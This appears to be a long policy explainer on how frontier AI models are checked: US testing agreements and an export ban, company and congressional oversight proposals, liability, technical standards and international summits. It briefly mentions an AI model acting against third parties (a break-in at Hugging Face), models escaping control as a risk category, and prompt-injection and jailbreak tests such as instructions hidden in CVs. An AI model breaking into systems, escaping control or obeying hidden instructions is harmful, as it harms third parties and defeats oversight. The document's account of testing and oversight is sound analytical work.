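| The company itself | The company | Everything, including the training data and the weights | Managers decide whether to add safeguards, delay or release |
| An industry body | Member companies | What members agree to share | It can criticise or expel a member, but has no legal power unless a law grants it |
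| An independent assessor | Usually the developer | What a contract or law allows | It reports to the company, and to a regulator if the law says so |
| A government tester without a veto | Taxpayers | The model before release, plus secret intelligence | It warns the company and other agencies, but the company may still release |
| A licensing authority | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Whatever it requires from applicants | The company may not release the model until it passes |

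Suppose a test shows, three days before a model's release, that the model can write working attacks on hospital software. If the company checks itself, managers who have promised the model to customers decide how much the finding matters. An independent assessor would write a report, and its effect would depend on who besides the company has a right to read it. A government tester could warn hospitals before the release, but only a licensing authority could force the company to delay it.

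The most powerful checkers usually start out knowing less about a model than anyone else who checks it. Company staff have watched it throughout its training, while a licensing official at first has only what the company hands over. The power to block a release is therefore of little use unless the official also has a right to see the evidence.

### Early access and the export ban

At first, the American government tested AI models under agreements with their developers. CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had done this work since the Biden administration. In May 2026 the department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

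At the start of June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before public release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency were to design this "voluntary framework" and develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave CAISI no role. The order also stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On paper, the government could test models but not block their release.

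On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

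Critics with very different politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order actually made approval before release mandatory, and cites both cases as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it.

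Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued in June that the order could not create a licensing system. It said the administration would need an existing statute or a new law, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. That reading of the order is sound, but the Commerce Department used export controls instead. OpenAI gave way to a request, without a formal ban. It had just seen a rival lose its two best models, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

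"Licensing" therefore fairly describes the effect on these two companies, but an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, written reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American version "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and that criticism is hard to rebut because the process is secret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

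OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight in the same ten days of June. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

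The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed each provision of the blueprint and concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up, so an underfunded CAISI would not delay any company. It also found that "severe risk", the term that triggers the evaluations, was undefined, and that CAISI would have to develop the missing test methods together with the companies it was evaluating. The blueprint would also override state laws on frontier AI. If Congress did this before building the testing system, there could be years with no working federal or state rules.

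Testing can change what a company does even if the tester can't block a release. If CAISI warned that a model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. OpenAI's blueprint supports liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but it gives this principle only one sentence.

On 10 June Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a release. Two days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market.

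In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said that it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe a much harder route to stopping a model:

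1. An evaluator, whom the developer may pay, finds an imminent risk and tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The department decides whether to act. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, reach the level of harm that California's law calls catastrophic, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.
3. The department asks a federal court for an order and makes its own case, separate from the evaluator's.
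4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator. It must consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

Under this draft, a company could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it. The burden of proof would fall on the government, whereas in aviation the manufacturer must get an airliner certified before it can carry passengers. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market.

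Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" targeted it. That seems likely, but a company can be right to want a judge involved even if its reasons are selfish. The draft's ban on the department ever setting standards for evaluators or for safe models is harder to defend. Hashim thinks the provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research are good. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

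OpenAI, meanwhile, was asking for stricter rules than before. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, with common testing and independent assessment. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory evaluation "gates" before deployment among the demands. Lehane's post is less definite, describing such a gate as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra before wider use inside the company. The post also calls on governments to set safety bars for when development should slow or stop, but does not say who would enforce them. OpenAI may now accept a government veto, but the post does not commit it to one.

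### The planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

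Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump directly against the regulator (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

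The companies then went ahead without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by late September they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was meant to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the article reports.

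The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A voluntary body would not have those powers or that oversight, so a company that disliked a test result could leave. Such a body could still be useful for agreeing on test methods and auditors' qualifications, which every stronger system would also need.

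### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

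The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on the first ones. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Control standards and reviews by an independent committee are due in January 2027. The companies face no penalties for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). IT Home, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the "critical areas" these teams must monitor had not yet been fully defined.

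The accord provides for independent assessors whom the companies choose and pay. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but without agreed standards, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Four weeks is very little time to find a firm with the necessary skills and negotiate what it may see.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for binding rules that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

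| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | Government may block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |

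The first version of FRONTIER, from July, had sponsors from both parties and would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version, has not formally joined the revised bill, so SAFE is the only one with support from both parties.

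SAFE is also the most demanding of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which addresses METR's point that some risks begin before release. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest option, but say its biggest problem is the time it would take to set up. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. SAFE would also need skilled evaluators in every frontier company, and the government would compete with those companies to hire them.

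Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects for all three. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes".

### Four objections to outside control

**Industry capture.** Companies that write or pay for the checks may shape them to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, worried that evaluators, who could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hassabis argues that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because large tests require top experts and a lot of computing power. Industry could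 fund the checks without choosing who does them if a regulator collected a fee from every developer and assigned the assessors itself. California's legislature has passed bills to designate qualified assessors and set independence rules for auditors, and OpenAI supported both.

Shana Mansbach of Fathom, a think tank, argued at a February 2026 panel that AI moves too fast for traditional regulation and that few people outside the frontier laboratories have the technical skill to oversee it (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). Fathom wants the government to define outcomes, such as child safety or controllability, and to authorise competing private organisations to test for them. Its co-founder, Andrew Freedman, made the same case when endorsing FRONTIER, in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

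Britain's experience suggests that a government can build the skills itself. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, told the panel that the UK AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general jailbreak at the beginning of 2025, and seven to ten hours for the latest models a year later. The institute was evidently able to break the safeguards and measure their improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private testing industry from nothing. The objection is therefore mostly about budgets and salaries, which are hard to fix.

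The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the government alone can block a company's revenue, an administration can misuse its veto to extract concessions, including over what a model may output. The export ban gave this warning some support. Anthropic had feuded with the administration for almost a year over military uses of Claude, and Transformer suspected that officials were motivated more by a wish to punish the company than by fear of the model. This is unproven, but outsiders cannot rule it out because there are no published criteria.

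Yet the ban happened without a licensing law. Refusing to pass one would leave the government with the same leverage and fewer limits. A good statute could require stated grounds, written reasons and a quick hearing. For example, it might let officials block a model for two weeks and require them to convince a judge before extending the block. Unlike Anthropic's draft, this would protect the public during the hearing, and it would still make a purely political ban hard to maintain.

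**Burden on small firms.** The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to protect established companies from competition. The Next Web similarly argues that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a small one would have to build a department to do it. Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan exempted developers with revenue below $50 million.

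Exempting firms with low revenue protects nearly all small firms, but it would also exempt a start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has sold anything. Exempting firms whose models have limited capabilities avoids that problem, although a firm must then run some tests to learn whether it is exempt. The government could offer those first tests for free, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

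### What liability and insurance could add

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so no official has to predict every danger or approve every model. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It seems to cover cases like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and the victim would not have to wait for a regulator to act.

Under Fathom's proposal, if an authorised independent organisation had verified a system, a court would presume that the developer had taken proper care, though an injured person could try to prove otherwise. Mansbach expects developers to seek verification to gain this legal clarity, to get access to insurance, and to attract buyers such as school districts, which would prefer a verified product. Hiroki Hibuka, a Japanese law professor on the same panel, doubted that executives would pay for audits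 without a clear economic benefit and suggested that governments could require audits in their own contracts. The presumption would also make Bullock's worry more serious, because developers could then gain protection in court by paying for the cheapest audit on the market.

Insurers could add pressure on developers before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so an insurer would charge more than that. It could cut the premium by up to about $500,000 for safeguards that halve the risk. The panel's moderator, Gregory Allen, noted that aerospace suppliers need a recognised quality certificate to get insurance. This pressure is still weak for AI because insurers have been refusing to cover products that use it, according to Mansbach. They have few past losses to base premiums on.

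Neither method works well for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion would go bankrupt whether an accident cost $100 billion or $10 trillion, so it has no more to lose from the larger one. An insurer would cap its cover well below either figure. Compensation also comes too late for people who have died. Liability could give developers good reasons to prevent break-ins, fraud and faulty advice, but somebody has to be able to stop the release of a model that might help to start a pandemic.

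## Why technical standards for AI have not converged

Anyone who checks an AI system needs something to check it against. In older industries, this is usually a technical standard, such as the impact test for bicycle helmets. Several organisations have published standards for AI, but most describe how a company should manage risk and leave the company to decide how safe its product must be.

### How committees write a standard

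The main international standards for AI come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to do the drafting. A standard usually goes through five stages:

1. A member proposes the standard, and the others vote on whether to start work.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft, often several times, until it reaches consensus. This means that no important party still strongly objects, which is less than full agreement.
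4. All the national bodies vote on a complete draft and send comments.
5. After corrections, and often a final vote, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

ISO estimates that the whole process takes about three years. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes extra steps for standards under the EU AI Act. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes the text. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft. The Commission then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, products made to the standard have a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts a product has to prove that it breaks the law.

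The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, took more than three years. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records that the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. OpenAI confirmed its limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the vote and had released GPT-6.2 by November. A committee this slow cannot write a test for a particular model, but rules about record-keeping or staff responsibilities stay useful when the model changes, which is one reason they came first.

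Experts join standards committees through their national bodies, and most depend on an employer to pay for their time. A large company can assign someone to a committee for years, which a charity or a start-up can rarely afford. The EU tries to compensate through StandICT, which has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each.

### What the main standards specify

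The American framework in the table comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Chinese standards marked "GB" are mandatory, and those marked "GB/T" are recommended.

| Standard | What it specifies | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A company's AI management system, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | None; the company sets its own criteria |
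| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on bringing AI into a company's ordinary risk management | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary activities in four groups: govern, map, measure and manage | None; users choose their own risk tolerance |
| EN 18286 (2026) | Quality management for providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act | None; it covers the provider's procedures |
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | Security of generative AI services in China, including training data and test questions | Minimum pass rates for answers |
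| GB 45438 (2025) | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content in China | None; it covers the form of the labels |

An outside auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, after checking that it assesses its risks, acts on the results and keeps improving. A restaurant kitchen can have a good management system in the same sense if the cook records the fridge temperature every hour, a named person checks the log and the owner reviews it each month, but the food is safe only if the fridge is at 4°C and not at 14°C. Similarly, two makers of hiring software could both earn the certificate even if one tolerated ten times as many unfair rejections as the other.

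The standards do not share a definition of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO's general guide to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Guide 51 defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, an unfair rejection that nobody discovers harms the applicant but may not affect the organisation's objectives.

The Commission gives a similar reason for not adopting ISO/IEC 42001. It prefers international standards where they fit, but found that this one's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, which Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and mainly supports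 Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company that follows it gains no presumption that its product is accurate or secure.

China's recommended national standard on generative AI, in effect from November 2025, largely repeats the committee requirements of February 2024, with their 90% and 95% pass marks. It is the only document in the table with a numerical test of a system's output.

### From a legal phrase to a test

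Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Accuracy means getting the right answer, robustness means continuing to work when inputs are faulty or unusual, and cybersecurity means withstanding attacks. The instructions for use must include the accuracy level and how the provider measured it.

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three areas, each with its own specifications. In July 2026 a draft on cybersecurity was open for public comment, and one on computer vision had finished its comment period, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). JTC 21, their joint committee, also plans a general standard on accuracy and robustness as the second part of a wider framework, whose first part, on logging, was still open for comment.

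A provider still has to turn such a text into a test. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, 100 of them are suitable, and a company compares two versions of its applicant-ranking tool. The last column shows a useless tool that rejects everyone.

| | Version A | Version B | Rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 60 | 5 | 0 |
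| Correct decisions | 93% | 95% | 90% |

Version B is more accurate by the usual measure, but it turns away 45 suitable people, compared with 10 for version A. An employer who pays for every interview might prefer B, while most applicants would prefer A. The company could measure both versions perfectly and still not know which has the "appropriate" accuracy.

Robustness and cybersecurity raise the same difficulty. The company could change the layout of each CV and count how many rankings move. It could also hide an instruction in the text, such as an order to rank this applicant first, and count how often the trick works. Someone then has to choose how much movement is acceptable and how determined an attacker the tool must withstand. Between the law and the result, people make value choices at every stage:

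| Stage | Who decides | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | Legislators | Requiring an "appropriate" level instead of a fixed one |
| Request for standards | European Commission | Whether to ask for minimum levels or only for methods |
| Draft standard | Committee | Which errors matter, and how much freedom to leave the provider |
| Measure of accuracy | Provider, within the standard | Whether rejecting a good applicant is worse than interviewing a bad one |
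| Test data | Provider | Whose past judgements define "suitable", and which groups need separate results |
| Attack tests | Provider | Which attackers to prepare for, and how many attempts to allow |
| Pass mark | Provider, unless the standard sets one | How many failures are acceptable |

A standards committee can narrow the choices that providers make later. If it required a separate count of wrongly rejected applicants, a provider could no longer hide those errors in an average. But the committee would then be deciding a question of fairness that legislators left open.

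In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI, an early attempt to derive tests directly from the EU AI Act. They translated the Act's principles into technical requirements, matched these to existing benchmarks and ran the suite on 12 language models. To test cybersecurity, for example, they tried to make the models abandon their instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 on these attacks and a Mistral model scored 0.38. The researchers found that models were weak in robustness and fairness, and that some requirements, including explainability, had no adequate tests.

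COMPL-AI showed that the wording of the EU AI Act can be turned into measurements, but its scores have no legal pass mark. Someone must also decide how much each benchmark counts towards a combined score. The researchers tested models on their own, whereas Article 15 applies to high-risk systems with a defined use. A model's high score for resisting attacks in a chat window would not show whether a hiring tool built on it can spot an instruction hidden in a CV.

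Later projects have gone further on one problem or the other. AILuminate, which the industry and research consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, grades a chatbot's answers to hazardous prompts in 12 categories. Its top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, while its middle grades compare the chatbot with reference models. A chatbot's middle grade can therefore change when the reference models do, even if the chatbot stays the same. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how a team builds a system and what the system does, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice. Their framework for outside assessors is meant to cover both the building process and the system's behavior, which suits the hiring tool better than a benchmark alone.

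### Why the European standards are late

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. By October 2025 the work was so far behind that CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

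Smith traces the delay to the complexity of the standards, the tight timetable and the limited resources of the standards organisations. JTC 21 is also one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, which slows consensus. The Act also contains requirements that no existing international work covered, so the committee could not copy a finished text. Admitting more consumer groups and small firms makes a committee more representative but probably slower, and a small drafting group has the opposite effect.

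EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems partly because the harmonised standards were late. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. Without them, every provider of a high-risk system would have to interpret words like "appropriate" for itself and defend its interpretation. The Commission had proposed starting the rules 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

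A fixed date prevents a slow committee, or companies that benefit from delay, from holding up the law indefinitely. But it also means that the rules for stand-alone systems will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. JTC 21's draft of EN 18286 went out for comment in late 2025, about a year before the standard gained legal effect. In July 2026, Danish Standards expected the drafts on bias and data quality to go out for comment that September. At the same pace, they would gain legal effect around September 2027, leaving companies about three months to adjust. If the standards are later still, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption of conformity.

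### Weighing the explanations

Engineers would probably first point to immature measurement. A committee cannot write a sound test for a danger that researchers do not know how to measure. This explains the lack of tests better than the lack of limits. Chinese officials had the same measurement science as everyone else and still set pass marks, because the state had already decided which answers were unacceptable.

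Handing value judgements to technical bodies therefore explains more. Committees on physical products also make value judgements, such as how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. But people broadly agree that head injuries are bad, and doctors can say which blows cause them. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, on which people agree less and for which there is no comparable physical test. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, objects to the Commission's decision to "delegate public policymaking on AI to a private body". A committee that took this criticism seriously would have good reason to write a procedure and let others decide the level of safety. If legislators, the Commission and the committee all leave that decision to others, the company makes it.

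Vranken's group also thinks industry has too much influence. In its sample of people working on the standards, 23 came from academia (16%) and 13 represented civil society (9%), according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Some consumer and other public-interest groups have an official role but no vote. The public could not easily check how companies used their position. When the group complained that the committee published neither minutes nor a list of participants, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to a code of conduct that includes transparency. According to AI Standards Hub, following the drafts used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes.

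The group took its complaint to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. She found no maladministration, and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures with such influence on EU law need to be transparent, and in November 2026 she asked the Commission for improvements, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

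The figures show that companies could have weakened the standards, but not that they did. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the European consumer body ANEC helped with EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. Companies also supply many of the experts on committees for electrical goods, yet those committees set numerical limits. Industry influence may make flexible wording more likely, but it cannot be the main reason AI standards lack such limits.

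Many safety practices assume that a developer runs the model, monitors its use and can correct it later. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, the developer can do none of this reliably after release, and users may remove the safeguards. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* adds that most closed models come with some built-in filters, whereas a firm using an open model often has to assemble its own from tools that overlap or do not work together. The lack of standards raises that firm's costs.

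However, open models are easier to test in some ways. Certain measures of a safety filter's accuracy require the probability it assigns to each answer, which some closed services do not reveal. A single standard would therefore have to accept different evidence for open and closed models. That is difficult but possible, and it doesn't explain why standards for closed models alone have not converged.

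Rivalry between jurisdictions explains why there are several sets of standards. The Commission hopes that its standards will let the EU "set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI", and it funds European experts partly to promote EU priorities abroad. China has written its political rules into its tests. Robert Dickens of the law firm White & Case said in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* that new AI laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", although some core principles are starting to emerge. Standards written to support these laws will differ in the same ways.

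But rivals cooperate on standards where their interests allow. American, European and Chinese experts all work in SC 42, and an agreement between ISO and CEN lets Europe adopt international texts in full. NIST has published a mapping of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which was possible because both describe similar management activities. The duplication may also be smaller than it looks. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared the work of two web and internet standards bodies and found less direct overlap than she expected readers to assume.

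Standards have therefore partly converged on how to manage AI risk, but not on how much risk to accept. Rivalry between the EU, the US and China explains some of that difference, but even without it, their committees would have no agreed limit on risk and no authority to set one.

### The Appia Foundation and other efforts in 2026

Companies have a practical reason to want more agreement. A developer that sells to banks in ten countries may have to answer similar questions about its safeguards many times in different formats. On 17 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to reduce this repetition. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, as well as firms that test or insure AI systems.

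Appia wants to turn the standards of ISO and others into criteria that an assessor can check, rather than replace them. Its specifications have two layers, one for what a standard or law requires and one for how to assess compliance. They come in modules, so each company has to meet only those relevant to its part of a system.

The most useful idea is what Appia calls *evidence pass-through*. For the hospital's triage assistant, the model's developer would show once that the model meets certain criteria, such as resisting attacks. The firm that builds the assistant could rely on that evidence and test only its own software, and the hospital could concentrate on its nurses and patients. Safety engineers have long wanted AI developers to supply this kind of information. Armilla AI, a member insurer, expects credible shared criteria to make AI systems easier to insure, which could help with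 the lack of data that has made insurers reluctant.

The method will work only if the assessors check how the parts work together. A model and a hospital database might each meet their criteria but produce a dangerous result together if the database records weight in pounds and the model assumes kilograms. Earlier evidence about the model also becomes unreliable once the developer updates it. The Appia Foundation says that each party remains accountable for its own role and use. This principle is right, but it does not specify what the hospital should test.

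Appia's independence is another concern. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* argues that a large vendor working alone would probably have produced a self-interested framework, and that the Linux Foundation gives rivals a neutral place to cooperate. That should stop Google from writing rules that favour it over Microsoft, but it offers less protection against rules that suit all the members at the public's expense. Members write the specifications. Appia has promised an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but had not formed it when it published its plans. The initial members did not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese AI developer.

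OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way to make companies' practices compatible across organisations and countries. OpenAI also takes part in SC 42 and a NIST-led consortium, and helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This gives one company a say in nearly every stage, from the first international draft to the criteria an assessor uses. Its participation also gives these groups knowledge that few outsiders have.

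TRACE, which the Linux Foundation also took on in 2026, has a narrower aim. It records the software, policies, data types and tools that an AI system used while running, and uses cryptography to make the record hard to falsify. An auditor could use the record to check that the system a hospital runs is the same one that was tested, which would help with Appia's problem of outdated evidence.

These efforts are too new to judge by results, since Appia was still drafting its specifications when it described them. They are most likely to succeed in standardizing how tests are reported. OpenAI wants assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results. Competing companies and governments could agree to disclose these details without agreeing on what score is good enough. Appia states that meeting its specifications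 is a technical result and does not make a product legal. A regulator in Brussels and a buyer in Tokyo could therefore accept the same test report and reach opposite decisions about the product.

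## What governments have agreed internationally

Technical standards committees have no authority to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. Governments could settle the question by treaty but have not. Since 2023 they have agreed on descriptions of the danger, voluntary promises by companies, joint research and, between the United States and China, a channel for warnings. The main treaty on AI sets no limit for frontier models, and China has not signed it.

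### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the declaration created no duties.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

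| Summit | What it added | What it dropped or left open | Who refused to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared warning about catastrophic harm; a plan for a scientific report | Any limit or duty | Nobody |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Company safety frameworks; a plan for shared risk thresholds | The thresholds themselves | China, which took part but did not sign the ministers' statement |
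| Paris, February 2025 | Jobs, energy use and wider access to AI | The warning about catastrophe and the plan for thresholds | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to computing and skills; company promises to test models in more languages | Any limit or duty | None of the major powers |

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organisations. That declaration was easy to sign because it relies on voluntary cooperation.

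The Seoul commitments have probably had the most practical effect, although they don't bind anyone either. Companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks, and several published their first shortly before it. California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers, so a voluntary promise can prepare the way for a law. Without a law, companies can change their minds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its own commitment to pause, and governments had no means of objecting under the Seoul text.

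### A treaty and a code of conduct

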